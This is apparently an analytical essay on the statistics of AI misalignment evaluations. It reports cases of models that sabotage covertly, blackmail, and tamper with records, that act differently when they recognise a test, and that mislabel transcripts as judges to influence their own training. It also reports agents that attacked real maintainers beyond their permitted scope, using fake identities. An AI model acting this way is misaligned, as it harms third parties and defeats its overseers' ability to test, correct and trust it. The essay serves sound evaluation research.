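We can use Fisher's exact test to compare Opus 4.7 with a model that had no hits. Take the 3 hits in the combined 40 runs as given, and assume that both models have the same rate. Each hit is then equally likely to fall in any of the 40 runs. The chance that all three belong to Opus 4.7 is

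(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) = 0.115.

The chance that all three hits belong to the other model is the same, so the two-sided p-value is 0.23. If two models had identical rates and three hits between them, the split would be this uneven almost a quarter of the time.

Even this calculation makes the difference look more significant than it is, because we chose Opus 4.7 for having the highest count. The 13 models had 9 hits in 260 runs, or 3.5%. If that were the true rate for every model, at least one would have three or more hits in about a third of such experiments. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

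If one model commits no sabotage in 20 runs, another must do so in at least 5 of its 20 for the two-sided p-value to fall below 5%. A study needs about 140 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 15% and 5%. In the fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, so 20 runs are plenty to distinguish those two. But the difference between GPT-5.4, which tampered in 17 runs, and GPT-5.5, which tampered in 13, is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models by rate.

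A comparison also depends on what counts as a hit. In the transcript that the team describes in detail, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a message to outside researchers, which she then posted. Because a human sent the message, a run like this does not count as a hit, and Opus 4.5 has 0 hits in 20 runs of the leaking scenario. The researchers did not count this kind of coaching because they had no reliable automated judge for it. It consists of many small steps, most of which look reasonable on their own.

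### What searching does to a rate

As with a red team's findings, the search does not weaken the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can covertly sabotage a training run. The rate from 20 fresh runs of the final description also remains valid, but the search causes problems when someone uses that rate to compare models or predict behaviour in other scenarios.

Suppose models A and B each misbehave half the time in 1 scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, so that each misbehaves in 2.5% of runs overall. The two sets of scenarios differ. A team revises a scenario until A misbehaves, then runs the final version on both models. A misbehaves in about half of its runs. B has only a 1 in 20 chance of being weak in the same scenario, so it probably won't misbehave at all. If the team had revised the scenario against B instead, the results would probably have been reversed. The search makes A look 20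 times worse than its average, and B's zero is hard to interpret because nobody looked for scenarios that would make B misbehave.

Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini had the highest rate of covert sabotage, as one would expect if the search had favoured its weaknesses, but Opus 4.5 had none. They developed the fraud scenario largely on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Opus 4.5 tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs. So a search doesn't always produce a high rate, and a low rate is better evidence of good behaviour the harder the researchers tried to raise it.

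Revising a scenario can also lower the rate of a behavior. Opus 4.5 leaked information more often in earlier versions of the leaking scenario, in which a human character played a more active part. The team then changed the description to test whether the model would leak on its own initiative, and it never did in 20 runs. Both results can be right for their own versions, but a reader who sees only the last version would not know that changing one character affected the result.

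In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues had already recommended treating results from Anthropic's earlier scenarios as existence proofs, not as measurements of how models compare in misalignment. One reason was that models which avoided the intended misbehaviour often did something else wrong.

### Testing on fresh variants

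One remedy is to write many variants of a scenario and randomly set some aside before the search begins. The team can revise the others freely, but it uses the reserved variants only once, to measure every model. In the example of A and B, if each model ran once on each of 100 reserved variants, we would expect 2.5 cases of misbehaviour from each, and the spurious difference would disappear.

This works only if the reserved variants come from the whole class and not from the team's best attempts. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios by combining four factors:

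- the goal of the research
- the method used
- whether the research threatened to replace the tested model
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

A rule like this shows which class the rate covers. But the team had chosen some of the research goals because they produced unusual behaviour in early tests of two Claude models, so some selection remained. The auditor could also undo the design when told to look for misalignment, because it sometimes changed a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework.

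Fresh variants can also share a feature that causes most of the misbehaviour. Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a scenario in which Gemini models summarised a budget that recommended replacing them. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. If every reserved variant contained a sentence like that, the measured rate could be about 30 times higher than if none did. The researchers also found that making environments more realistic and removing such nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

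In a discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of its authors argued that excessive sensitivity to trigger phrases is effectively a form of misalignment, because people will not manage to avoid every such phrase. This is a reason not to attribute the original rate to the prompt alone. The author was also wary of reducing complicated behaviour to an average, because the result depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. An average over a stated class of scenarios is still useful for comparing models, but it should be reported with the results for separate features, so readers can see which ones matter.

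Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared scenarios that do not favour any developer's models. These would make comparisons fairer, but later models could learn about them in training. Anthropic has acknowledged this risk for the blackmail test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Evaluators would therefore need to keep some variants private and replace them from time to time.

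A low rate on fresh variants is also more convincing if the same method has caught models that are known to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and had a person investigate them with an automated auditing agent. The investigator identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the Wilson interval for 3 in 3 extends down to 44%, and the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

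### Judges that respond to consequences

Lynch and colleagues also tested the judges. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The judge had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions, and the correct label was always non-compliant. In the standard condition, they also told the judge in the prompt that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave this way, so an accurate label would help train away the refusals.

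Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt instead said that compliant transcripts would be the negative examples, and was 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence. The transcripts and the correct label were the same throughout, so the stated consequence caused the change. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then argued against an accurate label because of its effect on training.

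The study's intervals come from resampling the 90 calls for each model and condition. Those calls repeat only 18 transcripts, so the intervals are probably too narrow for refusals in general. The drop for Opus 4.8 is far too large for this to explain.

Judges from other companies made fewer errors. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. But this comparison has the same weakness as the sabotage counts, because the team chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might change their labels to protect something else.

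A stricter definition, stating that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance, reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%. But the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. If a judge declines mainly when a transcript shows the behaviour, the rate measured from the labelled transcripts will be too low.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges of harmful content respond to consequences as well. Three judge models rated the same 1,520 answers with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The judges mostly became more lenient, even when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search found no mention of the consequence in that judge's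 reasoning, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal that the consequence affected its ratings.

The 9.8-point shift is the largest of 72 comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates it. The paper's overall significance test also counts comparisons with no change as lenient and treats comparisons that share a baseline as independent. The general tendency towards leniency is more credible than the size of any one shift.

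### How false alarms can produce nine hits

GPT-5.5 also judged the sabotage and leaking runs, but its 11.1% error rate does not apply to them because it answered different questions about different transcripts.

Suppose that no model ever leaked anything in the 260 runs of the leaking scenario, but the judge wrongly flagged 3% of them. The expected number of false hits would be

260 × 0.03 = 7.8,

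and there would be a 38% chance of nine or more, the number that the judge reported. A model that never leaked would have a 46% chance of getting at least one false hit in its 20 runs. Six models had exactly one hit each, so a 3% error rate could account for much of this pattern.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests with no stated consequence, the three judges called 9% to 14% of clearly safe answers unsafe on one benchmark. The leaking judge's false-alarm rate was probably lower, since it flagged only 3.5% of all runs. But in Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, every run that the automated grader flagged as sabotage and a person then checked was a false positive.

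Independent false alarms at these rates are very unlikely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 covert cases. A judge that wrongly flagged 14% of innocent runs would flag 11 or more out of 20 about once in 50,000 experiments. But the errors might not be independent. If Gemini often did the same ambiguous thing and the judge misread it every time, many of the 11 cases could be false alarms.

A judge can also change its verdict on the same text, as in Larsen's refusal tests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that a judge comparing pairs of answers changed 21.2% of its outcomes in an identical rerun, while the overall score moved by only about one point. Over hundreds of prompts, changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. But with one hit in 20 runs, a single changed verdict can double the count or reduce it to zero. A judge that sorts transcripts into categories may be steadier than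 one that compares answers, so how often it changes its verdicts needs to be measured separately.

Lynch and colleagues published all 260 transcripts of the leaking scenario. A reader can remove the false alarms from the results by reading only the nine transcripts the judge flagged, but would have to read many of the other 251 to find leaks the judge missed.

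## Whether the model recognises the test

Even a correctly labelled transcript shows only what a model did during a test, and a model might act differently when it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

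Researchers have used three methods to find out how a model would have acted if it had not recognised the test. They have compared runs in which the model writes that it is being tested with runs in which it does not, suppressed the recognition inside the model, and changed the parts of the input that suggest a test.

### What the model writes about the test

In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 whether the scenario was real or an evaluation. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was an evaluation, according to a summary by Lynch that Zvi quotes.

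This comparison does not establish that believing in a test prevents blackmail, because nobody assigned the model its conclusion. The conclusion came from the same random sampling as the rest of the run, so the two groups of runs may already have differed in other ways.

Suppose that in half of the runs the model's first sentences happen to weigh the ethics of the situation, while in the other half they dwell on the deadline. In the ethical half, the model calls the scenario a test 90% of the time and blackmails 0.4% of the time. In the other half, it calls the scenario a test 10% of the time and blackmails 61% of the time. Within each half, the conclusion has no effect on the blackmail. The rates are then

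- "real": 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 55%
- "evaluation": 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 6.5%

These match the observed rates. But if a researcher forced the model to write "real" in every run, its overall blackmail rate would stay at about 31%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes two explanations for a similar pattern in that model. An internal representation of the test may cause the model both to say it is being tested and to behave well, or writing that statement may itself inhibit misbehaviour. If the first explanation is right, deleting the statement from the model's reasoning would not change its behaviour. A researcher could investigate this by starting the reasoning with a sentence, chosen at random, saying either that the scenario is real or that it is a test, although the model might not treat that sentence like one it had written itself.

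Asking the question may also have made blackmail less common. Claude Opus 4's overall blackmail rate in this version must lie between 6.5% and 55%, whatever share of runs ended in each conclusion, compared with 96% in the main experiment. Blackmail was apparently much less common even when the model called the scenario real, though some other difference between the versions could be the cause.

The sabotage runs show no such gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). If suspicion and covert sabotage are unrelated, 7 is the most likely number of runs with both, given these totals. But the 95% interval for the difference is about −30 to +45 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

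Lynch and colleagues warn against a causal reading of this split too. They find it striking that the model with by far the most covert sabotage also voiced suspicion most often. No model outside the Gemini family voiced it in more than 2 of 20 runs. Both the suspicion and the sabotage could come from recognising the scenario as a test.

Recognising the test would then make a model behave worse, the reverse of the usual worry. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that the paper found effects in both directions. In some cases, a Gemini model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. If recognition prevents sabotage in some runs and causes it in others, the effects can cancel out, and a comparison of averages would miss both.

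A model may recognise a test without saying so. This was part of why Anthropic withheld full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company expected the model to recognise the test even when it did not mention it, because the scenarios were so similar. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test so often that Anthropic had too few runs without a mention for one of its analyses and had to use an earlier version of the model.

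### Suppressing the words for a test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tried to remove the recognition itself. While a language model processes a token, it holds its intermediate results in a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of such lists. To find the direction for a given word, the team measured how a small change to the list h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer's list at that position and later ones (t′), then averaged over 1,000 texts:

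J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns the final list into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction makes the model more likely to write its token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model read the blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the directions for "leverage" and "blackmail" became active at the emails about the affair. Those for "fake" and "fictional" were already active early in the prompt. The team then did the following:

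1. They took six prompts for the scenario and listed the 20 most active tokens at each layer and position.
2. From these lists, they chose 28 tokens that seemed to mark the situation as artificial, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing".
3. They removed the model's activity along those 28 directions at every position, in the layers where the lens gives meaningful readings.
4. They ran each prompt 30 times with the removal and 30 times without it.

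With the removal, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs (Wilson interval 0% to 2%) to 13 in 180, or 7% (4% to 12%). If the removal had no effect, a split as uneven as 13 to 0 would occur about once in 5,000 experiments.

These intervals apply only to the six prompts, which all describe much the same scenario. The 7% is also an average across those prompts. If all 13 attempts came from one prompt, its rate would be 43% and the rate for the other five would be zero, so no prompt would have a rate near 7%.

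In most of the altered runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused, reasoning, for example, that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Even the upper limit of 12% is far below Claude Opus 4's 96% in the original experiment. Recognising the test can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the two models, unless the removal left much of that recognition in place. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that knowing it was being evaluated may have driven part of Sonnet 4.5's original good behaviour.

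### What else the removal may have changed

The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it appears that the removal succeeded. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so removing the direction for "fake" should make the model write "fake" less often even if it still recognises the test in some other form. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete and captures only concepts that correspond to single tokens. If some recognition survived, removing all of it could have an effect larger than 7 points.

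The effect could also be smaller, because the same directions may have other uses. After failing to find a bug in some software, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent one, and at that moment the lens showed "fake", which seems to have marked the model's own dishonesty. If the direction works the same way in Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing it could increase bad behaviour by weakening a restraint that has nothing to do with tests.

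A control would help separate these explanations. The researchers could remove 28 unrelated directions, changing the list of numbers by the same total amount, and see whether blackmail also appears. Gurnee and colleagues report such controls for other experiments but compare the blackmail runs only with the unaltered model. In a task where the model had to avoid naming a concept, an equally large change to a different concept from the same category had a slight effect.

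Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) show why controls matter in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then changed the strength of 15 internal features to see whether this would restore its accuracy. Some features were related to testing or deception, and others were chosen as unrelated controls. The best result recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a control feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%.

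Recovering 21.8% of the 43 lost points brings accuracy to 25%, the rate expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Even the best feature raised accuracy to only 26%. The changes may therefore have made the model's answers random without revealing any knowledge. Randomness is a less plausible explanation for blackmail, since a model is unlikely to write a coherent threat by accident. But removing any set of directions might disrupt the model and make it worse at weighing ethical reasons.

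Anthropic had tried a related intervention before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. During the model's training, internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The company suppressed features of this kind and ran automated audits of the altered model and of control settings. The model tended to show more concerning behaviour in settings where it mentioned tests less, though the trend was noisy. It didn't show more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of these settings.

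In one audit, the unaltered model refused to train another model on user data marked "Do Not Use", citing the warning, the lack of consent and the law. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Anthropic cautions that individual transcripts vary by chance. Still, none of the reasons quoted from the refusal involves a test, so the feature may also help the model recognise that data is off limits.

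Anthropic also checked whether the features predict behaviour when nobody alters them. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 prompts designed to tempt it. Among runs in which the model did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The company adds that recognising a test could improve a model's behaviour even if the model has no plan to deceive, for instance by reminding it of its ethical principles. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

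### Changing the cues in the input

Testers without access to a model's internal state can change the input instead. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what goes wrong if they don't. Let z be a cue that is more common in tests than in real use, such as a certain style of system prompt. A model's policy, π(a given h, z), is the probability that it takes action a after conversation h when the cue is z.

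Suppose two models give each possible response the same probability in every conversation, and with every cue, that occurs in a test. The probability of a whole transcript depends only on these probabilities and on the tester's messages, which follow the same rules for both models. Each transcript is therefore equally likely from either model, so the tester can't tell the models apart however many times the test is run. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability when the models differ in alignment, meaning how far they follow the intended rules across all situations.

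The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, so its conclusion follows almost immediately. It shows why a larger sample cannot settle whether a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is very low, but only for conditions in which the cue appears as it did in the test. The theorem does not show that any released model behaves well only in tests.

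In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the test, but in real use they are missing half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A second agent follows the safe path when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. In real use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second agent 48.4%.

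The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change. Let I be the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the situation is a test. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

√(2I), with I in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

For the guardrails, I is 0.216 and the limit is 66 percentage points. If a developer made its tests so realistic that I fell to 0.005, the limit would be 10 points, so a behaviour that never appeared in tests could still appear in 10% of real cases. Reducing the limit to a tenth of a point would require an I of 0.0000005. The calculation of I has to include every cue that the model can detect.

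The paper counts any reliance on such cues as evaluation awareness, even if the model has no representation of a test. The second agent only counts guardrails. A language model might similarly be more careful with formal prompts only because its training examples of careful behaviour were formal, and so behave differently in tests.

To show that a language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, to answer every request with a label. The correct label was "refuse" after a system prompt that announced an evaluation and "comply" after one that announced deployment. The model always chose correctly on new requests with the original system prompts. A tester who used only the evaluation prompt would conclude that it always refuses.

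The results were very different when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning:

| Meaning of the reworded prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Of the 2,880 outputs, 459 (15.9%) had the correct label, compared with 100% before. The errors were 1,920 outputs that contained neither label and 501 refusals under deployment prompts. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop of 84 points as the share of cases in which the model selected a different policy, but the outputs with neither label don't show which policy the model selected.

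When the model did produce a label, it was "refuse" 959 times out of 960, whichever setting the prompt described. The model had learned to respond to particular wording, and there was little sign that it had learned what an evaluation is. None of the reworded evaluation prompts exposed the "comply" policy. The experiment therefore shows that someone can train a model to pass a fixed test and do the opposite under another fixed prompt. It provides no evidence about how often ordinary training produces this result.

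Researchers can also rewrite a test so that it reads more like real use. Gurnee and colleagues checked prompts from eleven sets of evaluations that had been rewritten this way but kept the same tasks. The rewriting lowered their internal measure of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

To learn whether recognising the test affects behaviour, an evaluator could randomly give each run the original or the rewritten prompt. Suppose the model recognises the test in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 50% with the rewritten one, and blackmail rises from 0% to 3% of runs. If the rewriting never causes recognition and affects blackmail only by preventing recognition, it prevented recognition in 30% of the runs that used the rewritten prompt and caused blackmail in a tenth of those.

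That calculation fails if the rewriting changes anything else that affects the model's behaviour. For example, deleting a sentence about wiping a model's weights makes a scenario less theatrical but also removes a threat. Nguyen and colleagues found that a suffix about deployment restored 83% of Llama's lost accuracy, far more than any internal change did. The suffix may have changed whether the model recognised the test, but it may also have weakened the instruction to do badly.

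### What "if it were real" leaves open

These experiments concern behaviour under different conditions. The split for Claude Opus 4 covers runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was real. The suppression experiment concerns what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do if it did not represent the scenario as a test. A developer usually wants to know what the model would do under a third condition, in which the scenario is real.

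The last of these is ambiguous. A model responds only to its input, so if a real company sent it the exact text of the blackmail scenario with the same settings, the elicitation probability would be the same as in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would presumably judge the real emails fictional too, and would almost never resort to blackmail. On this reading, the relevant evidence is the original 0 in 180, not the 7%.

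But a real company's emails would almost certainly be different. They would probably look less staged, and they would also differ in ways unrelated to recognition, such as offering the model someone else to contact. The 7% figure comes from the staged text with only the recognition removed, or as much of it as the 28 directions carry. Using it to predict behaviour in a real company requires assuming that the other differences don't matter.

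A model may mistake some real cases for tests. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 30% of them, its rates of 0% with recognition and 7% without it would give an overall rate of about 5%. The actual share of real cases mistaken for tests depends on how closely real traffic resembles tests, which the suppression experiment does not measure.

### Recognition as a mask

A glass packed in foam is fragile, but it would not break if someone dropped it, because the foam protects it. Philosophers would say that its disposition to break is masked. Such cases are a problem for the simple view that an object is disposed to do something if it would do it under the right conditions. By analogy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have a disposition to blackmail that is masked by its recognition of the test. Gurnee and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the removal reveals a propensity that was otherwise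 "entirely concealed".

A model that recognises a test is like a glass packed in foam. Dropping the packed glass 180 times would provide little evidence about how easily the glass itself breaks, and a model's behaviour in a test it recognises may similarly differ from what it would do without the recognition. Foam can be removed without changing the glass, but the network that recognises a test also does everything else the model does. The directions for "fake" and "testing" may serve several purposes, so removing them could also change other behaviour.

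An unpacked glass usually breaks when dropped on a hard floor, but the altered model refused to blackmail in 93% of runs. If the alteration did uncover a disposition, it was a 7% chance of blackmail on these prompts. This supports the claim that the model might blackmail someone if it did not recognise the test, but not the claim that it would.

If a Gemini model deceives people because it believes it is in a test of deception, recognising the test triggers the behaviour instead of masking it. If recognition improves Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by reminding it of its principles, other reminders might work in real use. A researcher could test this by adding an ethical instruction to the prompt while suppressing the 28 directions. If blackmail disappeared again, that would suggest that the model needs a reminder of its principles, not specifically the belief that it is in a test. A company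 could supply that reminder in its system prompt.

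## Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute with safeguards off

In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people on the live internet, whereas the people and companies in the agent experiments described so far were fictional. AISI had set the agents a hacking challenge on a simulated computer network, given them internet access, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block a model from helping with or carrying out cyberattacks.

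AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two such networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted outside the network it had permission to attack. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

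### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were alike and independent, the Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs that went wrong because one run can contain several actions. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, and Mythos 5's 17 came from the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
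|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. At Mythos 5's rate, 122 runs of that model alone would have produced about 26 with unsanctioned actions. If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same rate, their results would differ at least this much only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

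That test assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, so Sol might have done less if it had run alone. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. If eight of that model's nine runs had only continued what the first one started, there would be only one case of Mythos 5 beginning such activity unprompted.

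The instructions also varied, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted network. The faulty prompt cannot explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had everything they needed. But measuring how often Mythos 5 takes such actions under correct instructions would require separate counts for faulty and correct prompts, and new runs that started without the leftovers of earlier ones.

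### What a real act establishes

In the July incident, the accounts existed and real people received the messages. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The incident therefore shows that the behaviour occurred under those conditions and had real effects, without relying on the accuracy of a simulation. In a simulated test, the agent may succeed only because the simulated maintainer is too trusting, or fail because a simulated website doesn't work properly.

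It is also some evidence about the defences outside the test, since a real maintainer recognised the harmful code. But one refusal is weak evidence of how often other maintainers would catch such code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Even a real act does not show what the model took its targets to be. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise, so this may have been a real case that a model mistook for a test. To find out whether the mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the incident in a simulation:

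1. They started from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, and produced the summary that an agent uses to carry on when its transcript becomes too long.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue the task from the edited summary.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the permitted scope.

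After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%). The additions changed what the model said about the maintainer much more than what it did, so a simple mistake about who was real does not explain the attacks well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, finding grounds to call its plan acceptable instead of weighing the evidence.

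They found a similar gap between answers and actions in five other models, but its size depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

These results concern a model that has already chosen a target and prepared an attack. They support the claim that Mythos 5 would continue from that point, but not the claim that it would reach that point.

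### A hundred simulated scenarios

In September, AISI reported a test of whether other models would start such an attack. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios in which an agent has failed in its earlier attempts at a difficult hacking challenge and seems to have internet access by accident. They ran each scenario five times with AISI's version of Petri, so nothing the agent did reached a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off.

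A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra delivered harmful code to a software project outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs. The figures were 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), but AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. The 95% interval for Astra would be about 25% to 33% if all 500 runs were independent, and about 20% to 38% if the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way. The correct interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

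The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour. The instructions for writing them described which situations were likely to do so. The rate would be much too high an estimate for ordinary security work. It may be too low for the scenarios themselves, since some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false account.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The July agents had a list of permitted networks and some forbidden systems, but no instructions about how to use the internet.

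In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human operator could have said no, so any claim that Astra "would" attack in these scenarios has to list the automatic reply as a condition, along with the missing classifiers.

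OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found that it attacked out-of-scope targets over four times as often as Sol. Both can be true if they concern different mixes of tasks. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 resembles AISI's scenarios, and on all other tasks Astra exceeds its scope 0.1% of the time and Sol 0.5%. Astra would then exceed its scope in 0.13% of all tasks and Sol in 0.51%, even though Astra is much worse in AISI's scenarios.

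The comparison between the models is harder to interpret because Astra wrote more often than the earlier models that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the increase, but they could not measure how much.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

AISI switched the classifiers off in July to measure the most that the models could do. With the classifiers on, an attack might fail because the model lacks the skill or because a classifier stopped it. Switching them off removes the second explanation, so the results are better evidence of what the model can do.

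In December, AISI reported another test with the same purpose. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is strong evidence that the two newer models can break into that network when their safeguards are off. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

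The September test instead aimed to measure how often the model attempts an attack that nobody requested. A classifier could hide this tendency. The would-claim under test is "If the model faced one of these challenges with no classifier to stop it, it would attack targets outside the scope." That condition can hold in practice when a developer runs a model internally without the filters, or when someone gets around them. AISI specifically warns about agents in internal research and other settings with privileged access.

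Customers use a different system from the ones AISI tested. OpenAI said after the July incident that the configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment", and AISI agrees. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's response to the December test, which was that AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. These are good reasons not to apply AISI's rates to the product, but they do not affect the claims about the models without classifiers.

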